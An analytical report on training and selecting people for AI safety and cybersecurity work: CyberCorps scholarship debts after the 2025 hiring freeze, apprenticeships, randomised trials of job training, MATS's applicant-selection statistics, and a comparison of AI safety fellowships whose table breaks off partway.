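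A course that runs all year could get even better evidence of its effects by using a waiting list. The *Evaluation Academy Final Evaluation Report*, from the UK government's Evaluation Task Force, describes a 2025 trial of this kind that randomly assigned civil service analysts to take a course first or wait. BlueDot Impact could ask some qualified applicants, chosen at random, to start six months later. Comparing the two groups just before the second one starts would show whether the course had increased knowledge or led people to apply for jobs. This comparison could not show effects five years on, because both groups would have taken the course by then.

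### ARENA's bootcamp

ARENA's May and June 2026 intake spent five full-time weeks in London on hands-on work with large language models, with an optional extra week on neural network basics. At 40 hours a week, the five weeks come to 200 hours, nearly seven times the length of BlueDot Impact's technical course. Participants write code throughout, so they get the coding practice missing from a discussion course.

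ARENA has published impact reports based on surveys of participants at the start and end of the programme. The reports have no comparison group, so they have the same limits as the MT-DIRC ratings. People who give up five weeks to learn engineering would probably have kept learning some other way if ARENA had turned them down.

ARENA could measure what a group adds more easily than most programmes because its whole curriculum is free online. It could take applicants near the admission cutoff and randomly offer some a place in London and others a stipend to work through the same material alone for five weeks. Six months later, both groups would take the same practical test, such as reproducing a published result or finding faults in AI-written code. If the people who studied alone did nearly as well, ARENA could teach many more people for the price of the London programme, but if most of them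 had given up in the second week, the trial would have shown that studying in a group is valuable.

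## Apprenticeships and service scholarships in cybersecurity

The US government has used both service scholarships and apprenticeships to train people in cybersecurity. A service scholarship pays for a degree, after which the graduate has to find a government job. Like ARENA's participants, scholarship holders finish their training with no promise of a job. An apprentice, like a hospital resident, has a paid job from the first day of training. This difference mattered little while agencies were hiring. In 2025 many agencies stopped, and scholarship holders faced six-figure debts because they could not find the government jobs they had promised to do.

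### The CyberCorps bargain

The government set up the CyberCorps Scholarship for Service in 2000 to bring technical graduates into public service, where pay is usually lower than in industry. The National Science Foundation (NSF) gives grants to universities, which choose the students and pay their tuition and a living stipend for up to three years. In return, students complete a ten-week government internship and, after graduating, work in a qualifying government cybersecurity job for as long as they held the scholarship.

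NSF's *CyberCorps® Scholarship For Service (SFS) 2025 Biennial Report* (2026) sets out the scholarship's terms. Graduates must start the job within 18 months of graduating and have five years to complete the service. At least 70% of scholars should go to the executive branch of the federal government. The others may work for Congress, national laboratories or state, local and tribal governments, and up to 10% may teach at participating universities. Graduates who don't complete the service must repay the scholarship. Any amount they don't repay becomes a federal student loan, with interest from the date of the award. NSF can extend the deadline, and it can cancel the obligation in cases such as disability or extreme hardship.

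Only the student faces a penalty under this agreement. The universities select the scholars, and the government's Office of Personnel Management (OPM) approves their jobs and promotes the scholars to employers. But each agency decides whom to hire, and none has promised to hire anyone. Agencies may appoint scholars without an open competition, which is an advantage when there is a post to fill.

### The record before the freeze

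By 2022 the programme had awarded about $621 million to 4,707 recipients, or roughly $132,000 each, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity Workforce* (2022). NSF counts 5,341 graduates as of October 2025. Among those who had started a first job since 2015, more than 80% did so within six months of graduating. This figure leaves out graduates still looking for work, so a hiring freeze would barely change it at first.

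In NSF's evaluation, 72% of supervisors rated the scholarship graduates better than other employees in similar positions. But students compete for the scholarships, so supervisors might well have rated them as highly even if the courses had taught nothing special.

The programme has much less data on how long graduates stay in government. The law requires NSF to report this, and OPM tried to find out through surveys, but only 32% to 50% of recipients replied, which GAO judged too few for reliable results. Suppose 40 of 100 graduates reply and 32 of those still work in government. The survey would show 80% retention, but the true figure could be anywhere from 32% to 92%, depending on how many of the other 60 still work there.

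A later survey of 440 graduates who had finished their service one to eight years earlier has the same weakness. About half had stayed in their first position for at least three years, and about a quarter had left within two. NSF counts a move to a different position with the same employer as leaving, so these figures understate how many stayed in government.

The service obligation also makes early retention uninformative. A graduate who owes two years and stays for two may just want to avoid the debt. A better measure would be how many graduates are still in government two years after their obligation ends. NSF reports that in May 2025 OPM finished updating its student portal to collect lengths of stay, too late for NSF to include any results in its report.

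Campus directors had already noticed hiring problems when an AI version of the scholarship was still a proposal. Some told CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, in interviews about long waits for security clearances, uncertain federal hiring and hiring officials who did not know the programme existed. The directors also wanted NSF to judge them on more than whether every scholar joined the federal government. CSET recommended letting students start the clearance process before graduation. This would have mattered to students because the 18 months run until they start work, so a slow clearance uses some of that time.

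The directors also asked for more doctoral places. CSET replied that this should depend on how many doctoral graduates agencies need, since people with doctorates make up less than 2% of the federal cyber workforce. Universities may have good reasons to want more doctoral students even if employers don't need them.

### When hiring stopped

In February 2025, as the Trump administration cut the federal workforce, scholars began receiving notices that agencies had withdrawn their job offers. Defense One's *CyberCorps talent pipeline buckles under Trump hiring freezes* describes cancellations at NASA, the Department of Health and Human Services and the agency that manages defence contracts. In August, campus directors learned that the next annual job fair in Washington would not take place.

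Agency interest may already have been weakening. At the January 2024 fair, 426 agency representatives met 835 scholars. A year later, shortly before the change of administration, 338 representatives met 946 scholars.

Some students had interned for several semesters at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and had expected their managers to help them get a permanent job. Many of those managers had since lost their jobs or left. In a July email, the programme's administrators advised scholars to "get creative" and look at state and local government. They also reminded scholars that contractor jobs don't count, so a graduate who did security work for a federal agency through a private firm would still owe the full amount.

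One Indiana University student, who already owed more than $100,000 from a first degree, expected to owe another $150,000 and told Defense One that they never wanted to work for the government again. About 250 scholars organised privately, and many sought legal help. A former White House official warned that professors might stop nominating students if they saw earlier nominees end up in debt. If that happened, the programme would attract weaker applicants for some time after hiring recovered.

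In November 2025, OPM announced that it would work with NSF on a "mass deferment" of the deadlines once that autumn's government shutdown ended. It said nobody had yet been required to start repaying. Nextgov/FCW's *OPM to pursue ‘mass deferment’ of deadlines for CyberCorps students* (2025) notes that OPM did not say how long the deferment would last. Some scholars had asked for 12 months. In CyberScoop's *OPM plans to give CyberCorps members more time to find jobs*, one scholar called the plan "performative" until it was in writing, and an organiser said more time would help little while agencies weren't hiring. A deferment postpones debt, but it also leaves scholars competing with the next class of graduates for the same few posts.

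Students also had trouble getting the internships they must complete before they graduate. In summer 2025, 27 universities gave 76 scholars supervised research on campus to make up for the lack of placements. That December, Route Fifty's *CISA opens 100 applications for CyberCorps students* (2025) reported new internships at CISA that could lead to full-time jobs. But a few months later the agency cancelled its summer internships because Congress had not agreed on funding for its parent department, according to CyberScoop's *CISA cancels summer internships for cyber scholarship students amid DHS funding lapse*. Some applicants had their plans disrupted for the second year in a row.

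### How many graduates are waiting

An OPM official told CyberScoop in 2026 that the agency was confident of placing nearly all eligible scholars within a couple of months. Slides for OPM's late-April *Advisory Board Meeting* (2026) list more than 700 scholars seeking placement. The latest public count appears to be 549 CyberCorps scholars, from *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions* (Kupor, 2026), a 2 June memo in which OPM's director urged agencies to hire from a pool that included them.

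| Date | What the agency counted | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Placement rate (OPM) | 92% |
| October 2025 | Placement rate (NSF) | 95.3% |
| April 2026 | Scholars seeking placement (OPM) | More than 700 |
| June 2026 | Scholars available to hire (Kupor) | 549 |

The drop from 700 to 549 may mean that agencies hired about 150 people, or that the two documents cover different groups. For example, the April figure could include students about to graduate, while the June figure might exclude people who had stopped looking. Neither document gives the number of scholars close to their deadline. Without an extension, a scholar who graduated in May 2025 would have reached the deadline in November 2026.

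Placement rates can be high despite this backlog because they appear to cover every class since 2001. If 95% of 5,000 earlier graduates found jobs and a new class of 400 found none, the overall rate would still be 88%. Prospective students would learn more by asking about the last two classes. At the average award up to 2022, training the 549 people in the June pool cost about $72 million, roughly the programme's whole budget for 2025.

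### A turn towards AI

NSF paused new enrolment in autumn 2025 and resumed it in January 2026. It has since renamed the programme CyberAICorps and widened it to cover the use of AI in cybersecurity and the security of AI systems. NSF announced the first university awards under the new name on 28 July 2026. Many of the students funded by these awards will probably not graduate until 2028 or later.

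Two days after those awards, OPM asked agencies to reserve posts and salary budgets for technology staff and for people starting their careers. Its *Guidance on Annual Staffing Plans* (Kupor, 2026) also tells them to list the technology posts they intend to fill through the scholarship and OPM's other recruitment schemes. Early-career staff should make up at least a third of outside hires in the 2027 fiscal year. This is more useful than another job fair because it asks agencies to set money aside. But the guidance sets no target for scholarship graduates, and agencies must fund the reserved posts from their existing budgets. The White House had meanwhile proposed cutting CISA's budget by $707 million.

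The June memo also listed 911 candidates who had passed a technical assessment and interview for Tech Force, a separate OPM scheme aimed mainly at early-career technologists. By mid-November the scheme had about 500 engineers, half its initial goal, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). The people counted in November may not all be from the June list, but vetted candidates do not seem to become staff quickly. Kupor mentions several causes of delay, including unavailable interviewers, unconfirmed funding and slow security checks. *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the same problem at an agency that was trying to rebuild after the previous year's cuts.

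### Who should carry the risk

CyberCorps trained people as planned, but training people does not create jobs for them. Suppose a government funds 100 scholars at $130,000 each, expecting to hire them all, and a hiring freeze then leaves only 50 jobs. The 50 graduates without jobs owe a total of $6.5 million. Better teaching might change which graduates are hired, but it would not reduce the number in debt.

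The obligation can therefore leave trainees in debt because of a hiring freeze they could neither predict nor prevent. A fairer agreement would pause the deadline for finding a qualifying job whenever the main employers stop hiring. It could also cancel the debt of anyone who had applied for a set number of suitable jobs and accepted any reasonable offer. Some graduates might then apply half-heartedly to avoid both service and repayment, but a funder could limit this by checking applications and interview records. Allowing a wider range of jobs would also help, although a scholarship that counts any security job would no longer direct people into government.

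A funder could also limit admissions to the number of posts that employers have agreed in writing to fill. That would have produced fewer cybersecurity graduates in the good years, but it would have forced agencies to say what they needed before students spent two years preparing.

Service scholarships would be even riskier in AI safety outside government. Many young organisations in the field depend on the same few funders, so one funder's change of plan could stop hiring at several of them. If a scholarship required two years of work at such organisations, its graduates might be unable to find a qualifying job. Unless the funder also guaranteed salaries, an ordinary grant would put recipients at less risk and probably be almost as effective.

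### Registered apprenticeships

An apprenticeship avoids this problem at the start, because nobody becomes an apprentice until an employer has a job for them. In the United States, the Department of Labor or a state agency can register a programme that meets certain standards. Apprentices normally complete at least 2,000 hours of supervised work, about a year full-time, alongside classroom instruction. Their pay rises as they gain skills, and they receive a recognised certificate at the end.

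In July 2022 the Biden administration began a 120-day "sprint" to expand registered apprenticeships in cybersecurity. That November, the White House announced that employers had taken on more than 7,000 apprentices and that 194 new programmes had been approved or were being developed. Only about 1,000 of the apprentices worked in the private sector. The largest share came from a military scheme in which service members record the hours spent on their normal duties and earn a civilian certificate.

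Such a certificate may help a sailor find work after leaving the navy, but it doesn't add a new person to cybersecurity. Most of the 7,000 therefore don't count as additional trainees. Even among the 1,000 private-sector apprentices, there may be some whom employers would have hired anyway and registered to take part in the sprint.

There is little good information on what happened to the sprint's apprentices, and the government does not appear to have published their completion rate. Across all registered apprenticeships, which are mostly in trades such as construction, the Department of Labor has put completion at under 35%. Completion rates do not distinguish apprentices who failed or lost their jobs from those who left early for better-paid work, using what they had already learned.

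The department also advertises that about 90% of apprentices who finish remain employed, with an average starting salary of around $80,000. These figures combine cybersecurity with every other occupation and exclude everyone who dropped out. If 100 people start and 35 finish, a 90% employment rate means that about 32 remain employed, but it doesn't cover the 65 who dropped out. A funder should ask for employment and pay data on everyone who started, collected a year or two after their apprenticeship was due to end.

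Many people want these places. In July 2026 the Pentagon opened applications for a cyber apprenticeship whose graduates earn industry certificates and qualify for civilian cyber jobs (Jamison, 2026, *DOW Opens Applications for Cyber Apprenticeship Program*). Within ten days it had closed them, after receiving more than 15,000, and an official promised further positions within weeks (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon closes cyber apprenticeship applications early after receiving over 15,000*). Many applicants were presumably unqualified or just curious, but the response suggests that apprenticeships are limited mainly by how many beginners employers are willing to pay and supervise. Technical AI safety organisations describe the same limit.

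### What randomised trials found about training linked to employers

Nobody appears to have run a randomised trial of cybersecurity apprenticeships. The strongest related evidence comes from Per Scholas, a nonprofit in New York that gives low-income adults free training for jobs in IT support. It took part in WorkAdvance, a trial by the research organisation MDRC that enrolled about 2,600 people at four training providers between 2011 and 2013, roughly 700 of them at Per Scholas.

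Applicants first had to pass a screening of their basic skills and motivation. Across the four providers, only about one in five qualified. MDRC then used a lottery to decide which qualified applicants could join and which would have to find other help. The Per Scholas group spent about 15 weeks preparing for a standard certificate in computer repair and support. Staff coached them for interviews, introduced them to employers and stayed in touch after they started work.

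In the second year after the lottery, people offered a place at Per Scholas earned about $3,700 more than the comparison group, a gain of roughly a quarter. Later follow-ups, the last after about seven years, still found gains of several thousand dollars a year. An earlier trial of Per Scholas and two similar programmes found earnings about 18% higher over two years. Nearly all of that gain came in the second year, because trainees had little time for paid work while studying.

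The lottery makes these results more trustworthy than any placement rate in this field, but they apply only to applicants who would pass a similar screening. The four in five applicants who did not qualify might have gained more from the course, or nothing.

Per Scholas's connections with employers may have mattered as much as its teaching. It had trained people for the same sector for years and knew what local employers wanted. Another New York provider, which trained people for environmental clean-up work, produced no clear gain in earnings by the second year. Lawrence Katz and colleagues analysed WorkAdvance alongside similar trials and concluded that such programmes raise earnings mainly by moving people into better-paid occupations and industries, not just by helping more of them find work. But the WorkAdvance trial wasn't designed to test which part of a programme made the difference,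 and the providers differed in many other ways.

The result may not fully apply to AI safety. Most participants had low-paid jobs or none before the training, so they had more to gain than a software engineer who joins a fellowship. New York also has thousands of employers that need IT support, while a fellow in AI safety may have only a few dozen to choose from. Participants also enrolled long before AI tools could handle routine support requests, so the same course might bring a smaller gain today.

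The method is still worth copying. Per Scholas chose occupations in which employers were already hiring, and its trainees owed nothing if they did not find a job. An AI safety programme could ask several employers to help set its final test and to interview everyone who passes. If they will not even promise interviews, demand for graduates may be weak, and the programme can take that into account before it admits anyone.

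### Rotating people who already have jobs

Governments can also develop skills by moving experienced staff between agencies. A 2022 law created the Federal Rotational Cyber Workforce Program, which lets federal cyber employees work at another agency for 6 to 12 months and bring what they learn back to their own. Arranging these rotations should have been easier than finding posts for new graduates, because the participants already had jobs and salaries.

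By May 2026, 13 agencies had taken part in the programme and advertised at least 106 positions. GAO found that 634 people had applied but only eight had won approval for a placement. In an October 2024 review, OPM attributed the low participation to a lack of eligible applicants and a lack of support from managers at their current agencies. Some applicants were contractors, who were ineligible. The review recommended lowering the qualifications for some positions and encouraging agency leaders to approve moves, but OPM did neither. It advertised no positions in 2025, and the programme expires in June 2027.

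Managers are understandably reluctant to release a skilled employee, because they lose that person's work for up to a year and much of the benefit comes only if the employee returns. The host agency has to supervise a newcomer who will leave just as they become useful. Applicants have the most to gain, but they can't take part if their manager refuses.

Secondments between AI companies, nonprofits and government would face the same problem, especially where one senior researcher supervises several juniors. A funder could pay for a temporary replacement as well as the person who moves, though someone with the same skills may be hard to find. Before advertising a secondment, the organiser should at least ask the home manager to agree to a departure date and decide who will take over the work.

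## Choosing whom to admit

The Pentagon's cyber apprenticeship drew more than 15,000 applications in ten days. AI safety fellowships receive fewer, but both have to guess from a form and a few tests which applicants will do good work. MATS compared its guesses with mentors' later opinions of the fellows and found that they matched poorly.

MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, when it first took open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025. The 2025 figure includes people who never finished applying. Among those who completed every stage, the rate was about 7%, so two equally competitive programmes can report different rates depending on whom they count. ERA, a paid in-person fellowship, may be harder to enter. The blogger yeedrag, who applied to seven programmes, believes it made offers to about 1% of applicants. A low rate doesn't show that the fellows are good, because the rate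 also falls when more unsuitable people apply.

### From 2,200 applicants to 120 offers

Until recently, each MATS mentor or research group reviewed its own applicants. Summer 2026 was the first cohort with a fully central review, and the fullest account of that review is an analysis that MATS (2026) compiled in May to plan its next round of selection. The analysis is unsigned and sits on a separate website, but MATS staff almost certainly produced it. It draws on internal applicant records and mentions work by a colleague whom MATS lists as running its application process. Its working notes suggest they used an AI coding assistant, which may be why some of the written conclusions don't match the tables.

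About 2,200 people filled in a first form, which MATS expected to take one to two hours. They described their background and chose broad research areas, and a language model removed applicants who clearly fell short. Language models then graded the remaining applications against written criteria. For experimental research, the largest area, research skill made up 50% of the score, technical skill 35% and soft skills 15%. Research experience in a distant field counted for 60% of its normal value.

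Roughly 600 people went on to the mentor stage, where they applied to particular "streams", each led by one or more mentors. The mentors ranked the applicants they wanted. MATS made about 120 offers, or one for every 18 initial applicants, and put about 63 more people on a waiting list.

The automated screening seems to have saved mentors a lot of reading. According to MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, streams almost never ranked anyone whom the language model had advised them to reject. This evidence is limited because the advice may have influenced the mentors, and mentors never saw applicants removed at the first stage. A fairer check would be to add 30 randomly chosen rejected applications to the mentors' pile without identifying them.

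The analysis also recommends a fixed cut-off, on the grounds that people with low total scores had essentially no chance with mentors, but the table in MATS's *B6 — How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* shows otherwise. Streams ranked 19% of the lowest-scoring tenth at the mentor stage, 7% of the next tenth, 30% of the third and 2% of the fourth. Excluding the lowest 30% would have removed about 32 of the 130 people in the table whom mentors wanted. Some of them may have come through a separate process that one mentor ran, so the loss among ordinary applicants could be smaller, though not zero.

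### A coding test and the mentors' ratings

Nobody had yet rated the summer 2026 fellows when MATS wrote the analysis, so the evidence on performance comes from earlier cohorts. In three of them, applicants took the same test from CodeSignal, a company that sells coding assessments. MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares the scores first with admission and then with mentors' ratings of those who got in:

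| Cohort | How well the test predicted admission (AUC) | Correlation with mentors' ratings | Fellows with both a score and a rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh | 0.71 | −0.11 | 57 |
| Eighth | 0.70 | −0.18 | 70 |
| Ninth | 0.78 | +0.02 | 71 |

AUC ("area under the curve") is the chance that a randomly chosen admitted applicant scored higher than a randomly chosen rejected one. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect predictor 1. Applicants with higher coding scores were clearly more likely to be admitted, but among those admitted, they did not receive better ratings. Each correlation between scores and ratings is uncertain by about ±0.25. Their average is about −0.09 ± 0.15, so a useful positive relationship among fellows is unlikely. The test did no better at predicting mentors' ratings of research execution, where coding should matter most.

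Other application data predicted mentors' ratings somewhat better. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combines the coding score with education and background and, for the two later cohorts, with reviewers' scores for qualities such as publication record and motivation. Together, these accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings (R-squared) in the three cohorts. MATS summarises this as at most 25%, which is too low for the last two cohorts.

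Even so, those two figures probably overstate how well the application data predict outcomes, because the analysts tested each formula on the same 55 to 67 fellows they had used to build it. Six to nine random numbers for each of 60 people would typically reach 0.10 to 0.15. MATS's *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* found that the most consistent signal was the reviewers' score for an applicant's publications. Fellows with higher scores also published more afterwards, though some of them would have kept publishing without MATS.

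The ratings are also a crude measure. Mentors score fellows separately on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, but MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* finds that a single overall factor accounts for 60% to 69% of the variation. This is probably a halo effect, where a mentor who is pleased with a fellow rates them higher on everything, though good fellows may also be good at everything. Ratings also depend on how strict the mentor is and whether the project worked, and no application test can predict either.

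The halo makes it hard to settle an argument about whether MATS fellows are improving. A critic has said publicly that typical fellows were getting worse and that half of them could not explain why AI might be an existential risk. A MATS representative replied that mentors' ratings and other measures of technical ability had risen consistently. MATS's *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* reports average ratings of 7.20, 7.34, 7.16 and 7.52 out of 10 over four cohorts, which is closer to flat than to a consistent rise. But mentors may expect more as fellows improve, and the same fellow would get a different rating in a cohort where more mentors care mainly about experiments.

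### Why a useful test can look useless

MATS's analysts recommend dropping the coding test or giving it less weight. They may be right, but ratings exist only for people who got in, and that alone can hide a test's value. Imagine 100 applicants in four equal groups. Being a strong researcher adds four points to the rating a mentor would give, and being a strong coder adds two. The programme admits everyone with at least one of these strengths:

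| Applicants | Number | Mentor's rating if admitted | Admitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong coder, strong researcher | 25 | 8 | Yes |
| Weak coder, strong researcher | 25 | 6 | Yes |
| Strong coder, weak researcher | 25 | 4 | Yes |
| Weak coder, weak researcher | 25 | 2 | No |

Across all 100 applicants, strong coders would average 6 and weak coders 4, so a coding test is informative. Among the 75 admitted, both groups average 6, because the weak coders are all strong researchers, who could not have got in otherwise, while half of the strong coders are weak researchers. Someone who studied only the fellows would conclude that coding made no difference.

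Statisticians call this collider bias. It often comes with a simpler problem, range restriction, in which nearly everyone admitted has a high score, so the scores vary too little to predict much. MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* shows this kind of drop in predictive power. The total score predicts which experimental applicants mentors wanted with an AUC of 0.82 in the whole pool but only 0.68 among those who reached the mentor stage. The higher figure is partly circular, since applicants with low scores usually didn't reach a mentor.

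There are also signs of the coding trade-off. In all three cohorts, fellows with higher coding scores tended to receive lower ratings for commitment to the mission (correlations of −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14), as we would expect if some weaker coders were admitted because they were unusually committed.

The coding test might therefore still be useful for sorting the whole pool, though the example doesn't show that it is. If coding added nothing to a fellow's rating, the strong coders admitted in the example would average 4 and the weak coders 6, so the correlation would be negative. MATS's three correlations could come from a modestly useful test or from a useless one that carried less weight in admission.

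The example doesn't justify using the test to choose between strong candidates, either. Among people who clear the other hurdles, a higher coding score apparently doesn't predict how a mentor will rate them. The applicant yeedrag, whom MATS rejected despite full marks of 600, knows of people who got in with 480 or 500, so fellows' scores did vary. A low pass mark to exclude people who can't program is much easier to defend than a ranking. MATS could test whether even a low pass mark is worthwhile by admitting a few randomly chosen applicants who fall below it but are otherwise strong, and comparing their mentor ratings with everyone else's.

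### Work samples, interviews and references

Employers have studied the same problem for about a century, and researchers usually adjust their results to account for rejected applicants, who have no job performance to measure. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put the correlation with later job performance at 0.54 for work samples (in which applicants do part of the job), 0.51 for structured interviews and 0.26 for references. In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same questions and interviewers mark the answers on a fixed scale.

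In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues argued that many of the adjustments for range restriction had been too large. They lowered the estimates to 0.42 for structured interviews, 0.33 for work samples and 0.19 for unstructured interviews. At 0.42, about 64% of the candidates in the top half at interview would also be in the top half at work. Too large an adjustment can make a weak test look good, so this revision is a reason for caution when range restriction is used to explain a poor result.

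Medical schools have occasionally been able to track applicants they initially rejected. In 1979 the Texas legislature required a medical school in Houston to admit 50 more students after it had filled its class. These students came from near the bottom of the school's ranking of about 800 interviewed applicants, yet they did about as well as their classmates in coursework and clinical training. McMaster University in Canada later replaced the traditional interview with a series of short tasks, each with a different interviewer. The applicants it accepted did better on national licensing exams than those it rejected who studied elsewhere in Canada, though McMaster's teaching may explain part of the difference.

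Two much smaller studies come from student groups that ran introductory courses on effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good. At Yale, the organisers compared interview scores with how involved people later became in the group. Over four intakes the correlations were −0.23, 0.10, 0.01 and −0.07. With at most 17 people in an intake, the true correlations could be strongly positive or strongly negative. But in the two spring intakes the group had admitted most of the people it interviewed, so the lack of data on rejected applicants explains little of the weak correlation there. The organisers decided to admit everyone above a basic standard.

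At the London School of Economics (LSE), applicants discussed an article and worked on estimation problems in groups of four to six while a facilitator took notes. Their scores on this exercise strongly predicted how well they contributed to the course's discussions, but written evidence of altruism, open-mindedness and career promise did not. The exercise was a work sample, since the course consisted of discussions. The overall application score did not predict involvement in the student group, an outcome close to the one Yale had measured. The two results are compatible because a realistic exercise can predict the same activity a few weeks later without predicting who will still be involved in a year. The LSE sample was small, and facilitators may have remembered whom they liked at the interview.

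MATS tried a work sample for research taste in summer 2026. Applicants read about a fictional AI-related problem, proposed explanations and decided what to investigate next. MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that streams ranked 47% of applicants with the top grade and 12% of those with the bottom grade. Test results were almost unrelated to the total application score, so the test measures something the score misses. Like the coding test, though, it has so far predicted only whom mentors want.

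The test also revealed that some applicants misuse AI tools, a problem that will grow. MATS flagged 24 people for this, and their average score matched that of the top grade. *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* warns that bad monitoring software adds noise, so a programme admits and rejects more of the wrong people. A short live conversation about the applicant's answer may be a better check than stricter monitoring, since someone who did the reasoning can usually extend it.

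References take applicants little effort but favour people who already have contacts. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, MATS sends referees a form with its own questions, so their answers are at least easier to compare than letters. In MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, streams ranked 19.6% of applicants with a referee from an AI safety organisation and 7.2% of the others. For the one cohort with the necessary data, MATS's *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* finds that mentors rated fellows with such a referee about a third of a point higher, but knowing about the referee did not help predict ratings once reviewers' scores were taken into account.

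A programme that relies on these referees will also tend to admit people who were already on their way into the field. In the call-centre trial, the least productive workers gained most from a mentor and were the least likely to volunteer for one. A fellowship could hardly admit only the weakest applicants, but if two applicants both seem able to do the work, the one with fewer connections probably has more to gain.

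### The price of being selective

Applying takes a lot of time. yeedrag spent about 61 hours on seven applications, 22 of them on MATS. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* records 35 to 40 hours for the autumn 2026 cohort, more than half of them on written answers for nine streams. In *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, an applicant for an earlier cohort describes writing answers for 13 mentors, three of whom offered interviews. The applicant then accepted a place with another mentor, whose questions they had not had time to answer.

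If all 2,200 applicants in summer 2026 spent two hours on the first form, and the 600 who reached the mentor stage spent another 20 each, they spent about 16,400 hours in total, or 137 for every offer. The 120 fellows would do 57,600 hours of research at 480 hours each, so applying would have taken more than a quarter as much time as the research phase. This estimate may be too high, because people who write about their applications may be more thorough than most. Some of the effort is also useful to applicants, as yeedrag found that ERA's difficult interview questions prompted useful thinking about AI safety.

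Long tests late in the process can be the most wasteful. One stream, which Anthropic and OpenAI run jointly, used a five-hour engineering exercise. MATS's *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports that 87 people completed it and six received offers from that stream, although other streams wanted about three in ten of those it rejected. The total application score barely correlated with exercise results (0.05), so it was a poor guide to who should take the exercise. But all 87 had already passed several rounds of selection, which again makes a low correlation hard to interpret.

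Some programmes are more careful with applicants' time. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* describes a written application followed by an automated assessment of about 20 minutes, and GovAI pays the smaller number who go on to its work test. ERA doesn't ask for references until an applicant has passed the first round. A programme that pays for every hour of testing will also think harder about whether it needs the information.

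Good applicants who are wrongly rejected are harder to count. The autumn 2026 applicant had no machine learning experience on their résumé and scored 435 out of 600 on a newer coding test. Eight of nine MATS streams and two other fellowships turned them down before OpenAI's safety team accepted them through MATS. MATS rejected yeedrag, but three other programmes made offers. One of them, SPAR, had first rejected yeedrag because of a misunderstanding, and made its offer only after two surprised mentors got in touch. Neither story shows which programme judged correctly, but good applicants evidently need several attempts.

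### Sharing assessments and redirecting applicants

Fellowships ask applicants for much the same evidence, so several people have proposed that the programs share it. Astra, another research fellowship, already lets applicants reuse their MATS coding score and references. Others have suggested a short common form to screen out people with little chance of admission to any fellowship, or a database that shows how far each applicant got in selection.

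It is safer for programmes to share evidence about applicants than to share admissions decisions. Suppose a capable but unusual applicant has a 20% chance of admission to each of five programmes. If the programmes judge independently, the applicant has about a 67% chance of at least one offer. If all five rely on the same screening, that could fall to 20%. A common store of references, test results and work samples would save most of the screening time while still letting each programme make its own judgement. Applicants would have to agree to this, and they should be able to replace old scores so that one poor result doesn't count against them for years.

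About 26% of applicants to MATS for summer 2026 had applied before. MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* finds that streams ranked 15.2% of them, compared with 6.2% of newcomers. Returning applicants may have improved since they last applied, or those who nearly got in may have been more likely to reapply. MATS can't tell which explanation is right, because it did not record the cohort they had applied to before. It also doesn't know how many promising people gave up after one rejection.

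The wording of a rejection letter could affect that number. A review of letters from more than 20 organisations found that nearly all advised people to reapply and almost half recommended BlueDot Impact, which is little help to people who have already taken its courses. The reviewer suggests separate letters for people who narrowly missed a place, need more training, applied to the wrong kind of programme or seem unlikely to fit. ML4Good, which runs introductory bootcamps, has seven versions of its letter and invites overqualified applicants to teach. *AI fellowship rejection letter templates and lessons* offers two letters for programmes to copy. Nobody seems to have tested whether better letters keep more people in the field, but a programme with hundreds of rejections could easily send two versions at random and compare how many people reapply.

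Applicants who narrowly miss a place deserve more than a rejection letter. Horizon invites the strongest applicants it rejects from its career accelerator to a workshop in Washington, pays their costs and adds them to lists of potential recruits. A fellowship that can't afford this could ask its waitlisted applicants for permission to pass their work tests and mentors' comments to another programme. The 63 or so people on MATS's waiting list would be an obvious place to start, since mentors have already judged them good enough to rank. They could also serve as a comparison group for later studies of the fellowship.

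## How technical AI safety fellowships compare

Technical AI safety fellowships match a newcomer with an experienced researcher and expect a piece of research at the end. One may last nine weeks and another more than a year. They may also differ in how many fellows share a mentor, who pays for housing, and whether the mentor's employer is hiring.

### Eight programmes side by side

AI companies run two of the eight fellowships. OpenAI (2026) set up its Safety Fellowship as a pilot for outside researchers, who work closely with the company's mentors but have no access to its internal systems. Anthropic's next cohort should start in January 2027, according to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program*, a notice for engineering students. Applicants need strong Python skills but no doctorate, publications or experience in machine learning. The tracks include AI safety, AI security,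 reinforcement learning and the performance of machine learning systems. Fellows on the last two could easily go on to make commercial models more powerful, so a funder interested in safety would need separate results for each track.

None of the other six belongs to an AI company. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* describes full-time research at a meeting place for AI safety researchers in Berkeley. Pivotal brings about 25 fellows at a time to London, and ERA's *About the Fellowship* describes a similar programme in Cambridge. SPAR is the only part-time programme. *Mentor*, a 2025 listing for SPAR, describes it as a volunteer programme.

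The table uses the cohort starting in January 2027 for MATS, LASR Labs and ERA, except that MATS's computing budget is from autumn 2026. Pivotal's pay is from an early 2026 listing by Harvard FAS career services, *Pivotal Research AI Safety Research Fellow / Senior Research Fellow*. A dash means the information is missing.

| Programme | Length and hours | Pay | Computing budget | Fellows per mentor | Location | Run by an employer? | Extension |
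|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 12 weeks, 40 hours a week | $19,200, plus housing and travel | $8,000 a month | About 1.2 | Berkeley or London | No | 6–12 months |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | About 4 months, hours — | Paid, amount — | — | — | — | Yes | — |
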